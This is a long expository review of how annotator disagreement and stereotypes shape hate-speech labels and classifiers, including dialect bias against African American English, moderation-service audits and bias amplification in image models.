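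Published vote counts show the effect of merging annotators' judgments. *Overview of DETESTS-Dis at IberLEF 2024* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Pastells and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 12,111 Spanish texts about immigration, consisting of tweets responding to racist hoaxes and sentences from comments on news articles. A linguistics researcher and two trained students judged whether each text expressed a stereotype.

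| Annotators who saw a stereotype | News comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,963 | 3,249 |
| One | 877 | 496 |
| Two | 178 | 359 |
| Three | 1,744 | 1,245 |

In 1,373 texts, the majority vote overruled a lone annotator who saw a stereotype, and in 537 it overruled a lone annotator who saw none. Most of the overruled judgments were therefore reports of stereotypes. The counts don't show whether the lone annotators were oversensitive or had noticed something the other two missed.

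### Agreement statistics

Dataset makers often report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement (Pₒ) with the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ):

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Each tweet in the table, for example, had three annotators, who form three pairs. All three pairs agreed on the 4,494 unanimous tweets, and one pair in three agreed on the other 855, so 89.3% of all pairs agreed. The annotators answered "stereotype" in 30.8% of their judgments. Two people who answered at random at that rate would agree 0.308² + 0.692² = 57.3% of the time. Kappa is then (0.893 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) = 0.75, as Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues report. For the news comments they report 0.57, but the same calculation on the published vote counts gives about 0.76. They may have measured agreement on a smaller sample.

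A shared stereotype can improve a dataset's agreement score because the formula for kappa does not refer to a correct answer. If annotators labeled every woman in a white coat "nurse" and every man in one "doctor", their kappa would be 1. It would be about 0 if they ignored gender and guessed at random.

Annotators may also agree because they would lose money by dissenting. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. They argue that platforms manufacture consensus by selecting workers who rarely disagree and rejecting answers that depart from the instructions, so workers learn to give the answer the client wants. The argument is plausible, but it rests largely on workers' reports and doesn't show how many labels this changes. The DETESTS-Dis annotators' weekly meetings on controversial cases may have had a similar but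 milder effect.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The DETESTS-Dis annotators also judged whether each stereotype was implicit, and kappa fell to 0.41 for the comments and 0.15 for the tweets. One implicit example translates as "We will end up being a minority in our own country." Readers have to infer what the writer thinks of immigrants, and an annotator who shares the belief may see only a statement of fact. But careful, unprejudiced readers could also disagree about how much a sentence implies.

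In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) investigated why annotators disagree in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the contested test posts, all three considered the post harmful but disagreed about whether it was hate speech or only offensive.

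The crowdworkers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that most of these annotators read the same content but had different thresholds for hate. This is reasonable, though a careless reader might also highlight an obvious slur. They did not compare posts about different groups, so their analysis can't show whether stereotypes affected the thresholds.

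### Does a contested label have a right answer?

The calculations above assumed that a post was harmless and that flagging it was an error. Some philosophers and researchers would object that a label is biased only if it departs from the correct answer, and there may be no correct answer about whether a joke is offensive. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, write that the same text may truly be offensive to some people and not to others. If so, two annotators who overrule a third have only reported that they feel differently, rather than corrected a mistake.

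The objection is weaker when annotators disagree about a fact. Whether a phrase in African American English is a threat or a greeting depends on how its speakers use it, and an annotator who doesn't know the dialect can be wrong. When everyone has understood a sexist joke, it is harder to say what would make someone wrong about how offensive it is.

Labels can be inconsistent across groups even when there is no correct answer. Annotators who call a sentence hateful when it is about Christians but harmless when it is about immigrants are applying different thresholds to the two groups. The counterfactual test detects this without assuming that either label is correct.

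The test still requires a judgment about which differences between groups are relevant. Someone might argue that a sentence is more hateful when its target has recently suffered violent attacks. That argument concerns the harm the sentence could do, which the label is supposed to record, whereas a belief that immigrants are hostile does not.

Majority voting can produce inconsistent labels even when every annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two sentences containing the same phrase may go to different annotators. If most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other group don't, the sentences receive opposite labels.

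### Whose answer should count?

One response to the objection is to defer to the people affected. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a group are usually best placed to judge whether a statement demeans it, because they would suffer the harm and tend to know more about it. They accept that not every dissenting annotator is better informed.

This approach has several problems. Members of a group often disagree with one another, as they did over reclaimed slurs. Muhumuza and colleagues add that the work exposes annotators to repeated abuse of their own community, and that somebody must decide who represents it. At a minimum, they would want annotators to volunteer and to receive proper pay, content warnings and mental-health support. It is also unclear whom to ask about a post that has no target. A harmless post in AAE demeans nobody, but people who write that way lose out if a filter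 removes it.

Designers could instead set a single standard in the annotation guidelines, which Röttger and colleagues call the prescriptive approach. Each item then has a correct label, but if the guidelines contain a stereotype, labels that follow it count as correct.

Muhumuza and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that annotators rate harm from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between "hate" and "offensive". They expect this to reduce disagreement but haven't tested it. A platform would still have to choose the score at which it removes a post.

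Another option is to keep the distribution of answers, which researchers call a soft label. In *FairTransNLP*, Rosso, Taulé and colleagues describe a tweet telling women to give up on football and stick to fashion. Four of six annotators called it sexist, so its soft label is 0.67 sexist and 0.33 not sexist. This preserves the disagreement, but a platform still has to decide whether to remove the tweet.

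A soft label also depends on which annotators happened to see the post. In the pool where one person in five knows that a phrase is harmless, the chance that none of three annotators knows this is 0.8³, or 51%. About half of the posts containing the phrase would therefore get a soft label showing unanimous agreement that they were hateful.

The greatest difficulty is that the minority view may be the prejudiced one. Suppose one annotator in five sees nothing wrong with openly racist posts. A majority vote of three annotators would label such a post correctly about 90% of the time, while soft labels would give the prejudiced view 20% of the weight on average. The same 80-20 split can occur when the minority has knowledge that the others lack, and the two cases cannot be distinguished by the proportions alone.

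Annotators may also disagree more about posts on some groups than on others. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) examined whether disagreement was related to annotators' beliefs about the group's competence and warmth, and found no significant link with warmth.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a filter's designer needs to know who disagrees and why, and should then choose openly whose judgment the filter follows. They trained their system on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. It predicts how each of the thousands of annotators in the dataset would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will enjoy.

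The designer describes twelve jurors, for example six women and six men. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It repeats this with 100 different juries that fit the description and returns the median result. The designer can vary the jury by subject, so that more women judge comments about women. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

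The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for all annotators. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities had an overall error of 0.81, which supports the earlier evidence that demographics are weak predictors of an individual's ratings.

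Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's own annotators, and on average they changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. This shows that the choice of jury can affect decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. Some of the changes may have come from replacing the standard classifier with a more accurate model.

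The method lets a designer exclude prejudiced annotators, but also select them. Gordon and colleagues say that a jury of racists will produce a racist model. They recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries so that others can challenge it.

Fleisig and colleagues built a system that predicts which group a post targets and how members of that group would rate it. Information about the annotators reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 22%, and the error in predicting how much annotators would disagree by 33%. Questions about annotators' experiences online were as useful as questions about their demographics, so designers could avoid asking about sensitive matters such as sexual orientation. However, if the system misidentifies the target, it will predict ratings for the wrong group.

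### Training on separate answers

A simpler method is to train one model on all the annotators' answers without merging them first. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the same part of the model to process the text for all annotators, but gave each annotator a separate output layer trained only on that person's labels. The model predicted every annotator's answer to a new post, then took a majority vote of those predictions.

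This multi-annotator model scored 59.5 on the Gab Hate Corpus, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that balances false alarms against missed cases. The most common reason the two models disagreed was that the majority-label model had wrongly flagged a harmless post, often one containing a slur or the name of a social group. The multi-annotator model made fewer such errors but missed more hateful posts. Its results were mixed in a test on six emotions. Its clearest advantage was that the spread of its predictions corresponded better to actual disagreement among annotators, which could help a company decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

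Muhumuza and colleagues obtained less encouraging results when they trained three models on HateXplain.

| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on contested posts | Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's own labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

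Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the labels and that designers must change how they collect them. But the test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the majority label, which they consider unreliable. When annotators split two to one, a model that gave the minority's answer would be marked wrong. The model trained on each annotator's labels also averaged its predictions, and they acknowledge that this can suppress the minority view again. Still, that model was less confident when it was wrong, which is a useful improvement.

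Belay and colleagues grouped annotators who tended to give the same answers, merged the labels within each group, and trained models to predict each group's label. This method needs no information about who the annotators are. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, they report better classification than with majority labels or with a separate output for every annotator. They, too, measured success by how well the final answer matched the majority vote, so the improvement doesn't show that the models represent minority views better.

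### Contests on disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements contests (LeWiDi) were set up partly to develop better ways of scoring such models. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe the three editions in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. The 2021 contest had only one clearly subjective task, judging humour. In 2023 all the tasks were subjective, and they included detecting misogyny and hate speech. The 2025 edition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams had to predict either the distribution of answers to each item or each annotator's answer, rather than a majority label.

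The winning system in 2025 was a language model that read as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible before predicting the next one. Those answers improved its predictions a great deal, while demographic information made almost no difference. One team's smaller model did improve when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

Individual answers were often hard to predict. In the irony task, the winning team got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not test whether such systems can predict the answers of new annotators. None of the 2025 tasks concerned stereotypes.

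Six teams entered the contest built on DETESTS-Dis, which involved predicting both the majority label and the distribution of annotators' answers. The best system at predicting the majority label had learned from each annotator separately. It had an F1 score of 0.724 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.663 for a standard Spanish language model. The same team did worse than the standard model at predicting the distribution. The best team on that task had an error score of 0.841, compared with 0.255 for a perfect prediction.

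Rosso and colleagues conclude from this contest and a related one on sexism that training with soft labels clearly improves performance. The DETESTS-Dis results support this only weakly, because the organisers scored the two kinds of prediction on different measures and the systems differed in many other ways. Implicit stereotypes remained difficult to detect whatever the method, and both the standard model and the best team's system often classified texts containing them as having no stereotype.

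## Hate-speech labels followed from annotators to classifiers

Most of the evidence so far concerns one stage of annotation at a time. Two studies of hate speech followed labels from annotators into finished datasets and then into classifiers. One examined tweets in African American English (AAE), and the other examined posts that mention groups such as Muslims or women. Newer language models have overtaken the classifiers in both studies, and researchers have only partly repeated the tests on current moderation systems.

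### Dialect and the label "offensive"

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. The Davidson dataset, which Thomas Davidson and others published in 2017, contains about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, contains about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these.

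Neither dataset records the race of the people who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each one with a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The program had learned which words are common in areas with many Black or many white residents. It gives each tweet a probability of being in AAE and another of being in "White-aligned" English.

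In the Davidson dataset, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" but at −0.057 with "hate speech". Annotators therefore labeled AAE tweets offensive much more often than other tweets, but didn't label them hateful more often. In the Founta dataset, the correlations were 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". Almost all of the correlations held when the researchers removed every tweet containing any one word. The exception was the correlation with "hateful", which fell to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing reclaimed forms of the n-word.

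Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The table shows how often the classifiers gave a label to tweets that did not have it in the dataset.

| Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset: offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson dataset: hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson dataset: neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
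| Founta dataset: abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta dataset: hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta dataset: none | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers tended to flag inoffensive AAE tweets and to clear White-aligned tweets that annotators had flagged. Overall accuracy hid this problem. On the Davidson dataset, accuracy was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for White-aligned ones (87.5%), even though the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets. The two AAE figures can both be correct only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, leaving few inoffensive ones to misclassify.

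The classifiers also scored the dialects differently in a much larger collection of tweets without toxicity labels. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. Among 4,132 survey participants who had stated their own race, the averages were 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by white people, a comparison that does not depend on the dialect program. Both comparisons assume that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues did not test.

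### Keywords and swearing

Classifiers could produce this pattern even if the annotators had judged every tweet fairly. The Davidson dataset contains tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. Some of these terms are common in AAE. Others, such as "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", usually have nothing to do with hate. If most AAE tweets entered the dataset because they contained swear words, while more of the White-aligned tweets were about baseball, AAE would correlate with "offensive" even in unbiased labels.

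A skewed sample can also make a classifier's errors unequal across dialects, even if every label is correct. Suppose that 90% of the AAE tweets in a dataset are offensive, compared with 50% of the White-aligned ones, and that a new tweet's wording is twice as common in harmless tweets as in offensive ones. If the tweet is in AAE, its wording lowers the odds that it is offensive from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%. If it is White-aligned, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. A classifier that detects the dialect and flags any tweet with a probability above 50% will therefore flag this tweet only if it is in AAE.

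This objection applies less to the Founta dataset, which began as a random sample of tweets. But its makers then added tweets that contained Hatebase terms and had a negative tone. Another concern is that 48% of its annotators were in Venezuela and may not have known AAE well.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested how much of the gap keywords could explain. They trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. The classifiers used counts of words and short phrases, not a pretrained language model. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE or mostly in White-aligned English, then only on those containing a particular word. The table shows the rate at which AAE tweets received each label, divided by the rate for White-aligned tweets,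 so 1 means equal rates. The last row comes from a dataset labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists.

| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the reclaimed n-word | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset: offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Davidson dataset: hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Founta dataset: abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Founta dataset: hateful | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
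| Activists' dataset: sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |

Comparing tweets that share a word removes much of the gap in most rows. The reclaimed n-word was 15 times as common in the AAE tweets, so a classifier that reacts to it will flag far more AAE tweets. The largest exception is the Founta classifier on tweets containing "bitch". It flagged nearly all of them regardless of dialect, but labeled 7.4% of the AAE tweets "hateful" rather than the milder "abusive", compared with 2.7% of the White-aligned ones.

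Davidson and colleagues conclude that all five datasets contain substantial racial bias, but their evidence is weaker than that wording suggests, as they partly acknowledge. Nobody had checked which of the test tweets were abusive, and the remaining gaps may come from other words. The dialect program may also rely on some of the words that the classifiers treat as signs of abuse, which would exaggerate the gaps.

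Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained BERT-based classifiers on the Davidson and Founta datasets. They then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 African American English (AAE) tweets with a milder word of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share of tweets that the Davidson classifier labeled offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share that the Founta classifier labeled hateful fell from 27.9% to 5.5%. The presence of four kinds of AAE grammar, including the "be" in "he be working out", made little difference.

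These results confirm that swear words have a large effect, but its size is uncertain. When the researchers checked 50 reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and found an effect in the same direction, but the results depended heavily on the choice of replacement words. Harris and colleagues also reworded only AAE tweets and did not translate AAE grammar into its standard equivalent, so their experiment cannot show whether the classifiers penalise swearing more in AAE, or penalise the grammar when the meaning stays the same.

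Vocabulary does not seem to fully explain the bias against African American English (AAE). *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) examined six tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews. Most of the tools still showed bias against AAE expressions after statistical controls for grammar, types of vocabulary and meaning.

Even if swear words cause the gap, the annotators may still have been unfair, because some of these words mean different things in different dialects. Among AAE speakers, "ass" can simply add emphasis, so "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". In 2018, the commercial toxicity detector Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second less than 10%. An annotator who marks the first sentence offensive may have judged it by the conventions of another dialect. Comparing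 only tweets that contain the same word hides this kind of bias, because annotators may have misjudged the word itself.

### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators were misjudging AAE by varying what they knew about the same tweets. They chose 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five new annotations per tweet from each of three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet with its author's likely race. Workers answered two questions with "yes" (scored as 1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0).

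| Information shown with AAE tweets | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Estimated dialect | 0.44 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Author's likely race | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The same tweets received lower ratings when annotators knew the dialect, so labels meant to describe the tweets depended partly on what annotators assumed about who wrote them. Neither keyword sampling nor a real difference in swearing can explain this change, which makes it much stronger evidence against the sceptic's view than any of the correlations.

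But the lower ratings are not necessarily the correct ones. The workers, about three quarters of whom were white, might have used the new information to understand the tweets better, or they might have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues raise the second possibility, citing research in which this motive made people rely less on stereotypes.

The instructions also came close to giving workers the answers. Workers who were shown a tweet's dialect or its author's race read that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", with the reclaimed n-word and the suffix "-ass" as harmless examples. In the race condition, the worked examples included a tweet by a Black author that contained the n-word and was marked as not toxic. Workers also read that they might receive fewer tasks if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for". Some of them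 may just have complied. If so, the experiment mainly shows how strongly prescriptive guidelines can influence labels.

Workers were significantly less likely to say they were offended themselves in the race condition, but not in the dialect condition. This is weak evidence that some workers were trying to seem unprejudiced, which would give them a strong reason to deny being offended by an author described on screen as Black. But knowing who is speaking can also change whether a word really offends.

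Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by including AAE tweets that AAE speakers themselves find insulting. Better understanding should lower the ratings of only the harmless tweets, whereas a wish to seem unprejudiced would probably lower the ratings of both kinds.

The original labels can encode a stereotype whatever the annotators' motives. Harris and colleagues note that people often associate AAE with the stereotype of Black people as angry and dangerous. Labels that treat harmless AAE as offensive fit that stereotype, even if the annotators just didn't know the dialect. Such ignorance is at least as plausible a cause as hostility, since the later study of annotators' attitudes found only a very weak link between racist beliefs and ratings of AAE.

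Sap and colleagues show separately that knowledge of the dialect changes annotators' answers and that classifiers trained on existing labels penalise AAE. They did not train a classifier on the new labels, so their study does not measure how much of the penalty would disappear if better-informed annotators labelled the training data.

### Warmth, competence and hate labels

Three studies by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues follow stereotypes about the people mentioned in a post from annotators to classifiers. In the first, a survey, 857 American adults rated eight groups and then labelled posts about them. The groups were women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people, with seven posts for each. The researchers chose all 56 posts from those in the Gab Hate Corpus that its original annotators had disagreed about, where beliefs can influence the labels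 most.

Hate labels rose 3% for each extra point of perceived competence, or about 23% between the lowest and highest ratings. Each extra point was also associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Perceived warmth had no significant link with hate labels or disagreement. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that people are quicker to protect groups they respect and tend to ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

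The second study examined the merged labels that 18 trained research assistants had given the full corpus. Nobody had asked these annotators what they thought of the groups, so the researchers measured stereotypes in ordinary English, using word embeddings built from English Wikipedia. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. A group's competence score was the average similarity between its name and 192 words related to competence, and its warmth score was the same average for 184 words related to warmth.

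In this corpus the direction reversed, and posts that mentioned groups with higher competence scores were less likely to be labeled "hate". Warmth again had no significant link with the label, but annotators disagreed less about groups that scored high on either warmth or competence.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had emphasised the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, so they may have been more alert to attacks on them. Alternatively, posts on Gab may attack those groups more often, in which case the annotators may have labelled every post correctly. The survey used equal numbers of contested posts about each group, but the corpus contains whatever people posted.

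Of the group names on the list, "man" had the highest competence score and "elder" the highest warmth score. Many posts containing the word "man" are presumably not about men as a group, and this alone could make "competent" groups seem less hated.

In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus and counted their mistakes on posts mentioning each group. Two started from the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. The third was a support vector machine, an older method that used only weighted word counts from the posts. None was very accurate, with F1 scores of 48.2, 47.7 and 35.4 out of 100.

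All three classifiers made more false positives on posts about groups whose names had low warmth or competence scores. BERT flagged as hateful every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist", though some names were rare in the data. False negatives had no consistent pattern across the classifiers. BERT and the support vector machine missed more hate against groups with low competence scores, while RoBERTa missed more against groups with high ones.

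### Did the classifiers learn the annotators' stereotypes?

The paper's title says that hate-speech classifiers "learn" social stereotypes. The results show that the classifiers' mistakes follow stereotypes, but they leave considerable doubt about where the classifiers learned them.

The later studies measured how Wikipedia uses the names of groups, which may not match what the 18 annotators believed. The competence effect also changed direction between the survey and the corpus, so the classifiers cannot simply have inherited the effect found in the survey.

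The researchers counted a prediction as an error when it differed from the majority label, so the error counts leave out any stereotype that the classifier copied from its labels. The 46.3% figure for AAE has the same limitation, because it covers only tweets that annotators had not called offensive.

The classifier more likely produced many of the false positives because it treated a group's name as a sign of hate. If most posts that mention a group are hateful, the classifier will also flag harmless posts that contain its name. The second study found more hate labels on posts about groups with low competence scores, so the classifier should produce more false positives for the same groups, whether those labels were biased or accurate. Disagreement among annotators may also contribute, since some "false positives" could be posts that one of the three annotators had called hateful.

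Pretraining cannot be the only cause, because the support vector machine was trained only on the labelled posts and still showed the same pattern of false positives. Its false positives were less than half as strongly linked to competence as BERT's (coefficients of −0.09 and −0.23). Pretraining might therefore strengthen the pattern, but the classifiers also differed in accuracy and in how they represented text.

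Davidson and colleagues found similar evidence for dialect using simple classifiers. In both studies, the labelled data was enough for classifiers to learn the pattern. But neither study varied the labels while keeping the posts the same, so the pattern may have come from the selection of posts, the labels, or both.

Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection*, tried to test classifiers for stereotypes more directly. They used 300 pairs of sentences in English and Portuguese. One sentence in each pair expressed a stereotype, and the other made the same statement about a different group. They counted a classifier as biased if it labeled the two sentences differently. One classifier labeled "Gay men care more about fashion than anything else" as hate speech but accepted the same sentence about straight men. In another pair, a classifier accepted a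 warning about being robbed in a "Mexican neighborhood" but labeled the version with "Canadian" as hate speech.

Changing only the group named in a sentence makes these results easier to interpret than error counts, but the method assumes that both versions deserve the same label. A warning about robbery in a Mexican neighbourhood repeats a familiar slander and is arguably more hateful than one about a Canadian neighbourhood, yet a classifier that rated it as more hateful would count as biased. The method also tests finished classifiers, so it cannot show whether a stereotype came from the annotators.

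### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Companies that run websites often buy moderation as a service. They send a comment to a provider, receive a score, and decide which scores should lead to removal. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of these services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. They sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024.

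The services' scores still depended strongly on which group a sentence named. When the researchers replaced the name of a dominant group with that of a marginalised one in an otherwise identical sentence, scores usually rose. The increase was largest for LGBTQ+ people, especially for the word "gay", which raised the average score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was small for Black people and women, and words for Latino people often scored lower than words for white people.

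One of the test datasets, HateXplain, shows how a model could learn this pattern. In it, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled "hate speech", so a model trained on data like this would have few examples of ordinary sentences about those groups.

The audit provides less evidence about AAE. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and recorded the apparent reason for each. They attributed between 1% (Google) and 7% (Amazon and OpenAI) to dialect, and up to another 10% to reclaimed slurs, though some of the sentences with slurs may also have been in AAE. The dialect percentages do not show how often the services wrongly flag AAE. If only a few of the test sentences were in AAE, dialect would explain only a few of the errors, even if the services flagged every one of those sentences.

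Newer models still make mistakes with the words that caused many of the AAE errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on HateCheck, a set of short sentences in which hateful and harmless examples share much of their vocabulary. Three were recent "guard models", language models that screen requests to chatbots. On the English sentences, the systems flagged 26% to 61% of the harmless examples. The smallest guard model flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs.

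The same test shows why developers cannot solve the problem by making a system more lenient or more strict. The guard model PolyGuard missed only 0.7% of hateful English sentences without slurs or swear words, but it flagged 61% of the harmless examples. The keyword list missed 61% of the same hateful sentences and still flagged 53% of the harmless examples. Sabadin and colleagues used the guard models outside their intended purpose, which may have made the models look worse. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems. The study cites the earlier findings on AAE but did not test the dialect.

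Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, compared dialects using 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The open model toxic-bert gave the AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others, and scored them nearly nine times as high for "identity hate". Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and did not match them for content or swearing, so the objections to the 2019 studies apply here too. The model is also old, and its makers now recommend a successor.

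None of these tests compares how a current commercial service rates matched sentences in AAE and standard English. The closest evidence is Törnberg's experiment, in which language models used as annotators rated the AAE versions as more toxic. Even if researchers found the same gap in a commercial service, they would struggle to trace it to annotators, because outside auditors cannot see the labelled data used to train it.

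## When models repeat a pattern and when they amplify it

Many research datasets are public, so researchers can compare the pattern in the labels with the pattern in a trained model's predictions. The model may repeat the pattern, strengthen it or lose part of it.

### Three sources of a gap

In the earlier example of annotators who wrongly flagged more harmless posts about one of two groups, the true gap between the groups was zero and the gap in the labels was eight points. Now suppose that a model labels new posts from the same source. If its predictions also differ by eight points, it reproduces the pattern. If they differ by more in the same direction, say twelve points, it amplifies the pattern, and if they differ by only four, it attenuates it. The gap in the predictions has three parts:

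gap in predictions = true gap + gap added by the labels + gap added by the model

In the amplification example, the total of 12 has three parts. The first comes from who appears in the data, as with the photographs of chief executives, and is 0 here. The second, 8, comes from the stereotype encoded in the labels. The third, 4, is what the model adds. Most studies of amplification measure only the third part because they treat the labels as true.

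A model cannot separate the first two parts during training because both appear as a correlation between group and label. Findings about one may therefore apply to the other.

### The cooking example

The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term "bias amplification" to *Men Also Like Shopping* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017). They studied imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. For each activity, they calculated the share of pictures in which the person doing it was a woman:

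b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

Here c is the number of pictures with that combination. In the training labels, the cook was a man in 33% of cooking pictures, so the score for women was 0.67. In the model's predictions for new pictures, the cook was a man in only 16%, and the score for women rose to 0.84. The model had amplified the association by 17 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the figures as 33% and 68%, which are roughly the gaps between women's and men's shares before and after training.)

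Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5.0 points. For 66 objects in COCO, the image dataset from the survey of gender stereotypes, it was 3.6 points. Activities and objects that were already skewed towards one gender tended to become more so. For example, men made up 88% of the people labelled as "tuning" something in the training data and 100% in the predictions. However, the model amplified the gender association for only 46% of the activities.

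The cooking example from Zhao and colleagues shows a model amplifying a skew in who appears in the pictures. The photographs came from the web, and the labels recorded who seemed to be cooking in them. Zhao and colleagues do not suggest that annotators had mistaken men for women.

### Guessing gender from a keyboard

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the original score can mislead in several ways. For example, men make up 71% of the people in the COCO dataset but appear in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, which is less often than expected. The score still treats ovens as associated with men because men appear in more than half of those pictures. When the model linked ovens more strongly with women, the score recorded a reduction in bias.

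The score also combines two kinds of error. A model might report a keyboard because it sees a man, or report a man because it sees a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately. For a dataset of people who are or are not painting, the two differences are:

gender to activity: P(model predicts painting | woman) − P(labelled painting | woman)

activity to gender: P(model predicts woman | labelled painting) − P(labelled woman | labelled painting)

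The final score in each direction is the average of the differences calculated for every pair of group and category. An increase counts as amplification if the group and category appear together in the labels more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and a decrease counts if they appear together less often than that.

Suppose 75% of the women and 25% of the men in a dataset are painting, and a model predicts painting for 90% of the women and 10% of the men. The model exaggerates the existing association by 15 percentage points for each gender, so the gender-to-activity score is 0.15.

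This distinction changes how to interpret one of the best-known results from 2017. Men appeared in 70% of the training pictures with keyboards, but in 83% of the pictures in which the model detected a keyboard. The model detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, in 0.20% of them when the true figure was 0.32%. However, it identified people as men too often when a keyboard was present, in 78% of those pictures. Fixing the object detector would therefore have targeted the wrong part of the system.

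Much of the amplification in COCO also arose because the model predicted "man" too often overall, for 75.6% of the pictures. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off so that this share matched the true one, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. They did not repeat the check on imSitu, so the cooking result may not shrink as much.

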